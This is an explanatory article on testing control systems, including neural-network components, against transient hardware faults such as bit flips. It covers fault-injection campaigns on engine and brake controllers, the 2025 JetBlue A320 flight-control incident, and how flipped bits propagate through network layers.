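# Testing Learned Components of Control Systems against Transient Faults

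## Transient faults and computers that control machines

A transient fault is a brief disturbance that corrupts data or timing in a computer without damaging the hardware. The usual example is a bit flip, in which one stored or computed bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A bit flip in an office computer may spoil a file, but one in a computer that steers a car or moves an aircraft's control surfaces can make the machine move unexpectedly. Engineers therefore test control computers by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults into the real system or a model of it and observing the effects. This method was developed around hand-written software. Many control systems now also contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and it is less clear what engineers can conclude about them from the same tests.

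### The control loop

Cruise control in a car is a simple control system. A sensor measures the car's speed. The controller, a program on a small computer, compares the measurement with the speed the driver has set and computes a command. An actuator carries out the command by opening or closing the throttle. The car, the machine being controlled, speeds up or slows down, which changes the next sensor reading. This cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call it a closed loop because each command affects the measurement the controller uses to compute the next one.

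A common rule for the command is

command = A × e + B × S

where e is the set speed minus the measured speed, S is the running sum of all past values of e, and A and B are constants that the engineers choose. The first term reacts to the present error. The second handles lasting disturbances such as a long hill: as long as the car stays too slow, S grows, and the throttle opens further. S is an example of controller state, a value that the controller carries from one cycle to the next.

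Suppose the car travels at 97 km/h and the computer stores the speed as an eight-bit number, 01100001. A flip of the last bit changes the reading to 96, which has no noticeable effect. A flip of the first bit changes it to 225. The controller then closes the throttle, but the next correct reading arrives a few hundredths of a second later, and feedback can correct for such a brief wrong command. A flip in S has a longer effect because the controller keeps adding new errors to the corrupted sum, which stays wrong from cycle to cycle until the loop has corrected it.

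Learned components now fill several roles in such loops. In perception, a network uses camera images to estimate quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and the controller treats the estimate much as it would a sensor reading. In planning, a network chooses a path or a target speed, and a conventional controller follows it. Some designs use a single network to turn camera frames into a steering angle and a throttle setting. In these designs, a fault inside the network can reach the actuator without passing through any hand-written rule, unless the designers have added a check at the output.

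### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of the problem, such as the disturbance that flips a bit. An error is the wrong internal state that results, here the number 225 in the memory cell for speed. A failure occurs when the wrong state affects the component's output so that it no longer meets its specification, as when the controller closes the throttle on a car that is already too slow.

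A fault need not lead to an error, and an error need not lead to a failure. For example, the program may overwrite a corrupted memory cell before reading it. The chain also repeats at each level of a system, since the failure of one component acts as a fault in the next. A speed sensor that outputs a wrong value has failed, and that value is a faulty input to the controller. So testers have to report the level at which they looked for failures, whether that was the network's output, the command or the car's movement.

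Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once and goes away, but the error it leaves in the data may remain. A value that the program reads often but never rewrites stays wrong until someone reloads it, even though the memory cell works. A permanent fault, such as a transistor that has burnt out, stays until someone replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes at the same place, typically because of a loose connector or an ageing component.

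SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's space-weather centre, describes an accident involving intermittent bad data. On 7 October 2008, one of the three air data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 produced spikes in its readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart caused the flight-control computers to command the nose down, and the descent injured over 100 people. Australian investigators considered a particle strike extremely unlikely. They attributed the accident to the faulty unit combined with a design limitation in the flight-control software, which handled almost every other pattern of bad data correctly.

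### Causes and rates

Particles are the best-known cause of transient faults. Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons, some of which reach aircraft and the ground. When a neutron hits an atom in a chip, the collision can release enough electric charge to change a stored bit. Engineers call a bit flip caused by a single particle a single-event upset. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, classifies it as a soft error rather than a hard error, in which a particle permanently damages the chip.

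Voltage droop causes transient faults from inside the computer. When many circuits on a chip start working at once, the supply voltage dips briefly and the transistors switch more slowly. A signal may then arrive after the clock tick at which a register should have stored it, so the register keeps an old or wrong value. Electromagnetic interference from motors, radio transmitters or lightning induces stray voltages in wiring. It tends to corrupt messages and sensor signals travelling between components, so a test that flips bits only in memory does not cover these errors.

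Engineers state the rate of such events in FIT (failures in time), the number expected in one billion hours of operation. A memory chip with a rate of 1,000 FIT for bit flips averages one flip per million hours, so the owner of one machine will probably never encounter one. In a fleet of 10,000 machines that run day and night, with one such chip in each, a flip occurs about every 100 hours.

Altitude changes these figures considerably. Hess, Stange and colleagues, who exposed a flight control computer to a neutron beam at Los Alamos, were concerned with altitudes where neutron effects are at least 100 times as probable as at sea level. Solar storms can increase the upset rate further. During the storm of 11 November 2025, upsets in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte, according to estimates that SIDC attributes to British radiation experts. At that rate, a computer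 with one megabyte of memory would have one upset in roughly 17 hours, and a computer with one gigabyte would have about one every minute. This difference matters because a large neural network needs far more memory than a conventional control law.

Despite its name, FIT can measure the rate of any event, including bit flips that cause no failure. To convert a rate of bit flips into a rate of failures, engineers multiply it by the share of flips that end in a failure. If one flip in 50 does, 1,000 FIT of flips becomes 20 FIT of failures. Physicists can measure the rate of flips in a particle beam. The share that end in a failure depends on the software and the machine, and engineers usually estimate it by fault injection.

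### What can happen after a fault

Engineers commonly sort the outcomes of a fault into four classes. A masked fault leaves the result under examination unchanged. The program may never have used the flipped bit, rounding may have removed the difference, or a comparison may have come out the same despite the wrong number. A detected fault triggers a mechanism that reports it, and the system can then correct the data, repeat the calculation or switch to a backup. In a crash or hang, the program stops or runs on without producing output, for example because the flip changed a memory address or a loop counter. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that no mechanism reports.

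A crash is usually manageable if the machine can go without commands while the computer restarts. A watchdog timer, a separate clock, restarts the computer when the program stops sending it a regular signal. Silent data corruption is more worrying in a control system because the actuator carries out a wrong command just as it would a correct one.

Protections detect or correct faults that would otherwise be silent. Airliners typically use memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits from which the hardware can reconstruct a damaged value, but Daniels points out that these codes do not cover caches and registers inside the processor. The main defence in aircraft is redundancy. Three channels perform the same calculation, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them produce. Software can add further protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380,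 his team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. The team identified the critical data through a hazard analysis of the software.

The class of a fault also depends on what the observer measures. An observer who compares commands would class the reading of 225 km/h as silent data corruption, while one who checks only whether the car stayed within 2 km/h of its set speed would class it as a masked fault.

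### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose text is available in NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM*, part of an independent archive. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four to five seconds. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice by the French investigators, BEA, the event probably coincided with a switchover between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers.

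These computers, ELACs for short, send commands to the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft, and an A320 has two of them. According to the airline's report in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, JetBlue's technical staff used flight recorder data to trace the movement to the second ELAC and replaced it. On 28 November, in its alert to operators, *ATA 27* (2025), Airbus attributed the problem to ELAC B hardware running software version L104 and told airlines to return to the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

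The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, though ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* notes that regulators did not ground the aircraft type as such, and that the software fix essentially reversed a recent update. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 of the 2,007 affected aircraft on the US register might need the change, which would take three hours of work each. According to AeroMorning, Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

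The cause of the event is still disputed. Airbus warned operators of a vulnerability "in case of exposure to solar flares" and, in a public statement reprinted in ATC News' *Airbus update on A320 Family precautionary fleet action* (2025), blamed intense solar radiation that may corrupt flight-control data. But no solar proton event was in progress in late October, and SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the more plausible trigger. The large November storm cannot have caused the event because it came some two weeks after the flight, although some press coverage, such as Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight*, linked the flight to the solar activity that produced auroras over North America late that year.

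The evidence that a particle was involved is indirect. According to SIDC's second-hand account, Airbus ran possible scenarios on a simulator coupled to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. That conclusion depends on how complete the list of scenarios was. The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 29 January 2026, instead emphasizes that Airbus's own preliminary assessment identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. European regulators do not mention radiation either. In July 2026 they replaced their emergency order with EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which cites a malfunction of the ELAC as a possible factor, keeps L104 off the affected aircraft and permits later versions as well as L103+. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

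The two explanations are compatible because a fault need not become a failure. A particle can strike an ELAC whatever software it runs. If Airbus is right that earlier ELAC B versions are not affected, then a particle at most caused the fault, and the design of L104 let it become a failure. Daniels suspects that the new version contained a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked protective copies of critical data. He calls this a guess because Airbus has released no further information. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers suggested, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, that a condition in new code could in theory be more exposed to upsets than anything in earlier versions. Ishara (2026) reports in *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch* that passengers have since sued Airbus and the ELAC's manufacturer,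 Thales, alleging that the companies failed to test the system properly. Thales had told Reuters on the day of the recall that it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to Hepher (2025) in *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*.

The ELAC ran conventional software, written entirely by engineers rather than trained. Engineers can look for the unprotected variable in such software, add copies or a cross-check, and inject the same fault again to see whether the repair works. They can also test the whole computer under realistic conditions. In *Testing a Flight Control System for Neutron-Induced Disturbances*, Belcastro, Eure and Hess (2006) irradiated a flight control computer with neutrons while it was connected to a flight simulator, and reported that their new design enabled it to recover.

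A neural network's behaviour depends on up to millions of numbers that no engineer chose one by one, so there is no short list of critical variables to copy three times. Retraining can change all of those numbers at once, and the A320 recall suggests that a good record with one version may be weak evidence about the next. A network also makes errors when nothing is faulty, which makes it harder to judge what an injected fault has caused. Engineers can still flip the network's bits, connect it to a simulated machine and count the crashes, but that leaves open what such a test proves about a controller that they trained rather than wrote.

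## How fault injection is done on conventional controllers, and what it found

Fault injection is easiest to judge on controllers that engineers designed themselves, because they know what every variable in the program should contain. Testers run a campaign, a series of test runs in which they usually introduce one fault per run and compare the outcome with that of a fault-free run. *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms* (Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues, 2001) describes a campaign small enough to follow from start to finish, in which the team injected 9,290 faults into a computer that controlled the speed of a simulated engine.

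### A campaign on an engine controller

The program was a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which follows the same kind of rule as the cruise control described earlier. With e again standing for the desired speed minus the measured speed, it computed in each cycle

u = Kp × e + x

new x = x + T × Ki × e

where u is the throttle angle in degrees, Kp and Ki are constants, and T is the length of a cycle. The variable x corresponds to the running sum in the cruise control and is this controller's only state variable. Since the throttle can turn only between 0 and 70 degrees, the program limited u to that range. It also stopped updating x when the throttle had reached a limit and the engine did not respond, because x would otherwise have kept growing to no effect. Engineers call this precaution anti-windup.

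The controller ran on a real processor, the Thor, a 32-bit chip designed for spacecraft, while a workstation simulated the engine. After every control cycle, the workstation took the throttle command, calculated the engine's response and sent back the new speed, closing the loop.

The team injected the faults with its own software, GOOFI. Aidemark, Vinter and colleagues (2001) present it in *GOOFI* as a tool that engineers can adapt to different target systems and injection techniques. A GOOFI campaign has four phases, including a configuration phase in which the testers connect the tool to the target. The tool reached the bits in the Thor through the chip's scan chains, which are test circuits that let an outside computer read and overwrite many of the storage elements inside the chip.

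In the set-up phase, the testers choose the fault model and the workload. Vinter and colleagues chose single bit flips in 2,250 storage elements, 1,824 in the data cache (a small, fast memory inside the processor) and 426 in registers and other parts. For each run, the tool randomly picked one element and one moment when an instruction began. Each run lasted 650 control cycles, or ten seconds of engine time. The desired speed was 2,000 revolutions per minute for the first five seconds and 3,000 after that, while the load on the engine varied as it would in hilly terrain.

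The injection phase begins with the reference run, in which the tool executes the whole workload without a fault and stores the outputs and the final contents of the processor. The tool then resets the processor, restarts the workload and halts it at the chosen instruction. It reads the scan chain, inverts one bit, writes the chain back and lets the program continue. The run ends when the processor detects an error or when the 650 cycles have finished. The tool stores the results, resets everything and moves on to the next fault.

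In the analysis phase, the testers compare each faulty run with the reference run. Both runs use the same program, engine and hills, so the testers can attribute any difference in throttle angle to the flipped bit.

### Outcomes of the 9,290 bit flips

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of the fault at the end of the run | 5,733 | 61.7% |
| Correct outputs, but a wrong value still in the processor | 1,130 | 12.2% |
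| Error detected by the processor | 1,961 | 21.1% |
| Wrong output, always less than 0.1 degrees off | 329 | 3.5% |
| Wrong output, more than 0.1 degrees off for one cycle | 87 | 0.9% |
| Wrong output, more than 0.1 degrees off for several cycles, then converging | 39 | 0.4% |
| Output stuck at 0 or 70 degrees until the end of the run | 11 | 0.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the flips were masked faults, meaning they never changed a command. The processor's built-in checks caught about a fifth, most often because the program tried to access memory that did not exist or was off limits. The remaining 466 runs ended in silent data corruption. Vinter and colleagues classed 416 of these (89%) as minor, because the throttle command was either almost right or wrong for a single cycle, and the other 50 (11%) as severe. In the worst cases, the throttle stayed fully open until the end of the run.

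Severe failures made up 11% of the undetected wrong outputs but only 0.54% of all injected faults, so 1,000 FIT of bit flips in these storage elements would cause about 5 FIT of severe failures.

The team judged severity by the throttle command, not by the speed of the engine. Under its definition, a command that was off by 0.2 degrees for two cycles would count as severe, though a driver would hardly notice it. The test also could not show what happened after ten seconds, so an output that was stuck at the end of a run might have recovered later.

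Of the 50 severe failures, 49 came from bit flips in the data cache. The team traced these flips and found that most had hit the part of the cache that held x.

### Errors in the output and errors in the state

Control theory explains why x is the weak point. Askerdal, Gäfvert and colleagues (2002), in *A Control Theory Approach for Analyzing the Effects of Data Errors*, describe a data error as a number that the fault adds to one of the controller's results. In a simplified notation, their model is

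u(k) = (correct formula for the command) + η_u(k)

z(k+1) = (correct formula for the next state) + η_z(k)

Here k counts the cycles, z stands for all the values the controller carries forward, and η is the difference between what the computer stored and what it should have stored. For an isolated transient fault, η is zero in every cycle except one. The size of η depends on which bit flipped and how the computer represents numbers. In a floating-point format, a flip in one of the top bits of the exponent can make a value enormously larger. A fixed-point format has a narrower range, so the errors stay closer to the size of normal signals.

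A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of error. Let y be the deviation of a machine from its desired position, and let the machine and its controller follow

y(k+1) = 0.9 y(k) + 0.1 u(k)

u(k) = −y(k) + x(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.2 y(k)

All values start at zero, their correct value. A fault then adds 10 either to the command u for one cycle or to the stored state x.

| Cycles after the error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
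|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y after an error of 10 in u | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| y after an error of 10 in x | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.88 | 3.50 | 1.10 |

After one cycle the machine has moved by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 in both cases. The controller then replaces the wrong command with a fresh one, and y never again gets as far from zero. The wrong x remains in memory and pushes the machine in every following cycle. The controller can reduce it only by subtracting 0.2y each time, and after eight cycles x is still 6.4. By then y has reached its peak of 3.5, and it does not fall below 1.0 again until cycle 21. Any controller that carries values forward is vulnerable to this kind of error, including a neural network with a recurrent memory.

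Askerdal and colleagues applied the model to a brake controller that regulates slip, a measure of how far a braking wheel is from rolling freely. Normal slip lies between 0 and 0.2. A car turns if its left and right brakes pull unequally, so the team defined failure as a slip more than 0.01 from the desired value while the driver's demand was steady. An error of size 1 in the brake command, lasting one cycle, moved the slip by at most 0.0025. The same error in the integrator state, which corresponds to x, moved the slip by 0.77, about 300 times as far.

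Much of that factor comes from the difference in units. The controller multiplies the integrator state by about 64 when it computes the command, so an error of 1 in the state becomes an error of about 64 in the command. The persistence of the error accounts for the remaining factor of about five, which is not far from the 3.5 in the small example.

The team also worked out which bit flips would push the slip over its limit. The controller stored its numbers in 32 bits, with 23 after the binary point. Flipping any one of the lowest 26 bits of the brake command left the slip within the limit, but in the integrator state this was true only of the lowest 17. If a wrong value of size 1 entered the integrator in every cycle, the slip would be nearly five times over the limit after two cycles (0.02 seconds), so any recovery would have to begin before then.

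Engineers can do this calculation on paper before any prototype exists, but it assumes that the machine and the controller are linear, meaning that doubling an error exactly doubles its effect. Real actuators have end stops, and *On the Effect of Transient Data-Errors in Controller Implementations* (Gäfvert, Wittenmark and Askerdal, 2003) points out that with such limits a large error in the state can make the whole loop unstable, which a linear calculation would miss.

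### Range checks and recovery

Once Vinter and colleagues knew that x was the problem, they added a few lines to the program. At the start of each cycle, the program now checked whether x was between 0 and 70, the physically meaningful range. If it was, the program saved a copy; otherwise, it replaced x with the copy from the previous cycle. It checked the throttle command in the same way and, when the command was out of range, sent the previous one and restored the matching state. Engineers use the term "executable assertion" for a check that a program runs on its own variables during operation. The team called the repair "best effort recovery" because the old value of x is slightly out of date, although feedback soon removes the difference.

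In a second campaign of 2,372 faults, 5.2% led to undetected wrong outputs, nearly the same as the earlier 5.0%. The severe share of those outputs fell from 11% to 3%, so the checks turned severe failures into minor ones. The 3% represents only four runs, so the exact figure is uncertain. The team found no case of a throttle stuck at its limit. About three would have been expected at the earlier rate, so their absence could be due to chance, but a mechanism also explains the improvement.

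The range check cannot catch a wrong value that is still within range. In one run, x jumped from about 10 to 69 degrees, which passed the check, and the throttle command took about a second to settle.

A limit on how fast a variable may change can catch such jumps. In *Executable Assertions for Detecting Data Errors in Embedded Control Systems*, Hiller combined range and rate checks in a system that stops aircraft on a runway with a cable and two braked drums. The checks caught every error injected into counters, which may only increase in small steps. They caught little more than half of the errors in the two pressure signals that the program compares to regulate the brakes, because a flip in a low bit looks much like sensor noise. Overall, they detected errors in the monitored variables in 74% of runs, and in over 99% of the runs that ended in a failure.

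Those figures apply to errors placed in the seven variables that Hiller monitored. With errors at random places in memory, the checks detected 81% of the failures that began in the program's data area but only 14% of those that began in the stack, where a program keeps its return addresses and temporary values. The detection rate for both areas together was 39%. Hiller also repeated each injection every 20 milliseconds, which resembles an intermittent fault more than a single particle strike and gave the checks many chances to detect the same error.

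In *Software Mechanisms for Tolerating Soft Errors in an Automotive Brake-Controller*, Skarin and Karlsson also dealt with the stack. They tested a prototype controller for a car whose brakes would have no hydraulic backup. Early injections showed that a large proportion of the critical failures, such as a locked wheel or a long loss of braking, came from errors in the integrator state or in the stack pointer, the register that holds the current position in the stack. Skarin and Karlsson gave the integrator a rate limit derived from the largest change that the inputs could cause in one cycle. They also kept a copy of the stack pointer, compared the two after each function call, and restarted the program if they differed. Before coding these checks, they verified a model of them with SPIN, a program that searches all possible sequences of events for a violation. This exposed a case in which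 an early design failed to repair the integrator.

They then flipped every bit that the brake program used during three selected control cycles. Without the checks, about 1,000 of 88,000 errors led to a critical failure, compared with 39 of 93,000 with them. Of those 39 errors, 36 were in the program counter, which determines the next instruction and which neither check monitored.

Only 36% of the errors that Skarin and Karlsson injected were masked, against 74% on the Thor. They injected each error just before an instruction read the affected value, whereas Vinter and colleagues picked moments at random and so often hit values that the program was about to overwrite. The lower figure therefore does not mean that the brake controller was more fragile. Barbosa, Vinter and colleagues (2005), in *An Approach to Reducing the Cost of Fault Injection*, automated the choice of moments just before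 a value is read, and Barbosa reports in a master's thesis that this selection made injected faults about ten times as likely to have an effect. Percentages from two campaigns are comparable only if the testers chose the moments of injection in the same way.

Gäfvert and colleagues tried a remedy without explicit error detection. They calculated the largest command the controller could need in normal operation, 1.88 in their example, and limited the output to that value. When an error in the state pushed the command past the limit, an anti-windup scheme corrected the state as though the actuator had reached its end stop, and the state recovered within a few cycles. However, the fastest version of the scheme reacted to a brief error in the command by changing a state that had been correct.

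### Fail-silent, arbitrary and fail-bounded computers

These results bear on how much a designer should require of a control computer. The strictest requirement is that it be fail-silent, meaning it delivers either a correct result or none. Designers like this property because they then need only two computers to survive the loss of one. Voting among three or more, as in aircraft, is necessary only if a failed computer may output anything at all, which engineers call arbitrary or Byzantine failure. But low-overhead checks cannot make a single computer fail-silent, because a few wrong results always get past them.

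Prata, Rela and colleagues propose an intermediate model in *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*. A fail-bounded computer may deliver a correct result, no result, or a wrong result whose error stays within a limit set by its output checks. They argue that this suits feedback control because the loop handles a small wrong command as it would an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind.

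The bound holds only if the program actually runs the check. In their experiments, some faults made the program jump past the check and straight to the output. So they had the program run each check twice, add a different number to a running total after each success, and send the total with the result. A wrong total at the receiver means that the program skipped a check. They tested the scheme on the controller of a gas-fired pottery furnace by injecting almost 50,000 faults and estimated, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.009% of faults would escape detection. The protection added about 14% to the running time.

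In 2001, engineers compared the arbitrary, fail-silent and fail-bounded models on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They injected faults into its controller and judged each model by the quality of the resulting control. The pendulum is more demanding than a furnace because it leaves little time to correct a mistake, whereas a furnace changes temperature slowly. *On the Use of Disaster Prediction for Failure-Tolerance in Feedback Control Systems* (2002) describes experiments on the same kind of machine. It reports that feedback can compensate for wrong and late commands without any special mechanism, but that the system collapses if the errors are too large or last too long.

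That paper proposes an additional program, an "oracle", which calculates how the machine will behave under the failed controller. The oracle starts a recovery only when it predicts that the control algorithm will no longer be able to compensate. The limit therefore depends on what the algorithm can compensate for in that machine. A check that accepts any throttle angle from 0 to 70 degrees also makes a controller fail-bounded, but its bound is the throttle's whole range. *Low-Cost Fault Tolerance for Continuous Real-Time Control Systems*, a thesis, concludes more generally that designers can let a controller fail for a limited time, provided that the whole system does not collapse.

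### How strong the evidence is

Two independent methods make a strong case that state errors are the dangerous ones. Askerdal and colleagues derived this from equations, without injecting faults, and fault injection on the engine and brake controllers showed the same thing. These results were possible because engineers knew the control law exactly and the controllers had very few state variables. The engine controller had only one, so the team could trace a stuck throttle to it, say what values it could sensibly take and write a check in a few lines.

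Testers also knew what a correct result was. Hiller took the failure criteria from the specification of the aircraft-arresting system, which required a deceleration below 2.8 g, a cable force below a limit that depended on the aircraft's mass and speed, and a stopping distance under 335 metres. When Hiller ran the 25 test landings without faults, none of the checks raised an alarm, so a difficult landing alone could not explain an alarm in a run with a fault.

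A repeatable reference run matters because variation between runs can distort the results. One of Hiller's checks, on the command to the pressure valve, detected 11% of the errors in that command when it worked alone. With all seven checks switched on, the figure was 4%, although adding checks should never lower it. Hiller attributes the drop mainly to the system not behaving identically in every run. When the same fault can give different results, testers need repeated fault-free runs to learn how much variation is normal.

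Even under these favourable conditions, the results cover only part of the computer. Vinter and colleagues injected faults into half of the Thor's almost 4,500 internal storage elements. Skarin and Karlsson could not inject faults into their processor's internal registers, and they note that real particles sometimes flip several bits at once and may not hit all parts evenly. They do not consider their evidence conclusive, because small changes to a program or its use can significantly change how many errors simple checks catch.

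## What a bit flip does inside a neural network

A neural network may contain millions or billions of stored numbers, few of which have an obvious role of their own. Some engineers see this as an advantage. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues explain the argument in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*. A network has more computing units than its task requires and divides the work among them, so it should tolerate errors in a few. They add that engineers need to test this claim because the hardware that runs the network can still fail.

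### One layer of a network

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of many small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. It then adds another stored number, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums as they are. A neuron with two inputs therefore computes

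a = max(0, w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + b)

Each neuron outputs a number called an activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The last layer produces the network's output. One pass from input to output is called an inference. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during operation, but the network computes new activations for every input.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and bias 0.2. The sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2, and the neuron outputs 0.2. If a particle flips the sign bit of the first weight, the sum becomes −0.8 and ReLU turns it into 0. The next layer then receives 0 instead of 0.2, which is a small error. If the first input had been 0, the flip would have changed nothing.

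### Flips in floating-point numbers and integers

The size of the error depends on how the computer stores the number. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, eight bits for an exponent E, and 23 bits for a fraction called the mantissa. For ordinary numbers, the stored value is

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

For 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

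| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights. Flipping it in a number between 1 and 2 fills the exponent with ones, a pattern that the format reserves for special values. The number 1.0 becomes infinity, and 1.5 becomes NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. In numbers of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number. For example, 3.0 becomes about 6 × 10^−39, which is practically zero.

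The same flip can therefore do very different damage depending on the original value. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) measured this in one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier, with 65,536 injections for each of two exponent bits. The flip had little or no effect on accuracy for some ranges of activations and caused a steep drop for others.

Many language models use a 16-bit floating-point format with a shorter exponent, in which the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. Engineers often quantise networks that run on small computers, which means converting the weights to 8-bit integers. Each integer q represents the real number S × q, where S is a fixed scale factor. Some schemes also subtract an offset from q. In the usual integer format, two's complement, the top bit counts as −128. The integer 3 is 00000011, and flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125.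 With S = 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. No single flip can change this weight by more than 1.28, and the format has no code for infinity or NaN. However, quantised networks often keep their biases as 32-bit integers, where a flip can cause a much larger error.

### How the error spreads or disappears

In the two-input neuron, a flip in the top exponent bit of the first weight raises the sum to 1.7 × 10^38, and ReLU passes this on unchanged. The same flip in the second weight, which is negative, makes the sum about −1.7 × 10^38. ReLU turns that into 0, so this error does no more damage than the sign flip did.

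*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) reports this effect in a U-Net, a network that assigns a label such as "road" or "sky" to every pixel of an image. The U-Net tested had 31 million parameters (weights, biases and similar stored numbers) and labelled driving scenes. Flips in the top exponent bit of the biases did more damage in layers where more of the biases were positive.

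Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image and produce a grid of activations called a feature map. A flipped weight can therefore distort a whole feature map. A flipped activation starts at one position, but with three-by-three grids it spreads to nine positions in each feature map of the next layer and 25 in the layer after that.

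Normalisation layers, which keep activations in a convenient range, do not reliably remove the error. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, computes

y = γ × (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where z is the incoming value and all four other numbers are fixed after training. A huge z therefore gives a huge y. In the U-Net, these layers enlarged the values they received, and errors near the upper end of the number format overflowed to infinity.

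Language models typically use layer normalisation, which calculates the mean and spread from the current activations. If a bit flip corrupts one of four values, leaving 1, 2, 3 and 1,000,000, layer normalisation turns them into roughly −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. The corrupted value is now small, but the differences between the three correct ones have almost vanished.

Pooling layers shrink a feature map by combining neighbouring values. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each group, so it discards a wrong value that is too small but always passes on one that is far too large. Average pooling over four values divides the error by four, which still leaves an error of 10^38 far too large.

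NaN is especially persistent because almost any calculation involving NaN returns NaN. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* that even ReLU6, a version of ReLU that limits activations to 6, does not filter it out.

An error that reaches a classifier's output may still not change the result, because the result is just the class with the highest score. A network that outputs a steering angle doesn't choose the highest of several scores, so any error in its output goes into the steering command.

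### Harmful flips in experiments

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 155,000 single bit flips into their U-Net, 1,550 in each group of parameters. After a preliminary round covering all 32 bits, they concentrated on the sign, the exponent and the top three mantissa bits. They ran each corrupted network on ten test images and counted the pixels whose label changed.

Flips in the top exponent bit caused by far the most changes. The most sensitive parameter was γ in the batch normalisation layers. Each γ scales an entire feature map, and many were between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit produces NaN and ruins the whole image.

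The last layer had one bias for each of the six classes, so the team could predict the damage without injecting faults. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias makes the network assign that bias's class to every pixel, while the same flip in a negative bias makes it never assign that class.

| Original bias | Effect of the flip | Pixels whose label changes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | Class never wins | 0% |
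| 0.32 | Class always wins | 55% |
| −0.03 | Class never wins | 4% |
| 0.04 | Class always wins | 73% |
| −0.17 | Class never wins | 7% |
| 0.11 | Class always wins | 84% |

The first flip is harmless because the network never output that class anyway. The six average 37%, and the injections gave 34%. Engineers can explain the network's response to a fault here as fully as they can explain the engine controller's, which is rare for a network.

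In the quantised U-Net, flips in the 8-bit weights had very little effect except in the first layer, but the 32-bit biases remained sensitive. In the last layer, flips in bits 17 to 30 of the biases changed about 38% of the labels on average, and flips in the top bit changed 88%. Biases make up a tiny fraction of a network's parameters, so a random flip is much less likely to hit a bias than a weight. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe found in *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) that activation functions with an upper limit reduced the average damage.

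Exponent bits were also the most harmful in tests by Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested a small network that reads handwritten digits and Tiny YOLO, which detects objects in photographs, with roughly 9,000 faults in most layers. They counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the main prediction or shifted its confidence or position by more than 5%. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. The faults were permanent and held one bit of a weight at 0 or 1. Such a fault affects the output in the same way as an unrepaired bit flip, except that half of the faults do nothing because the bit already has that value.

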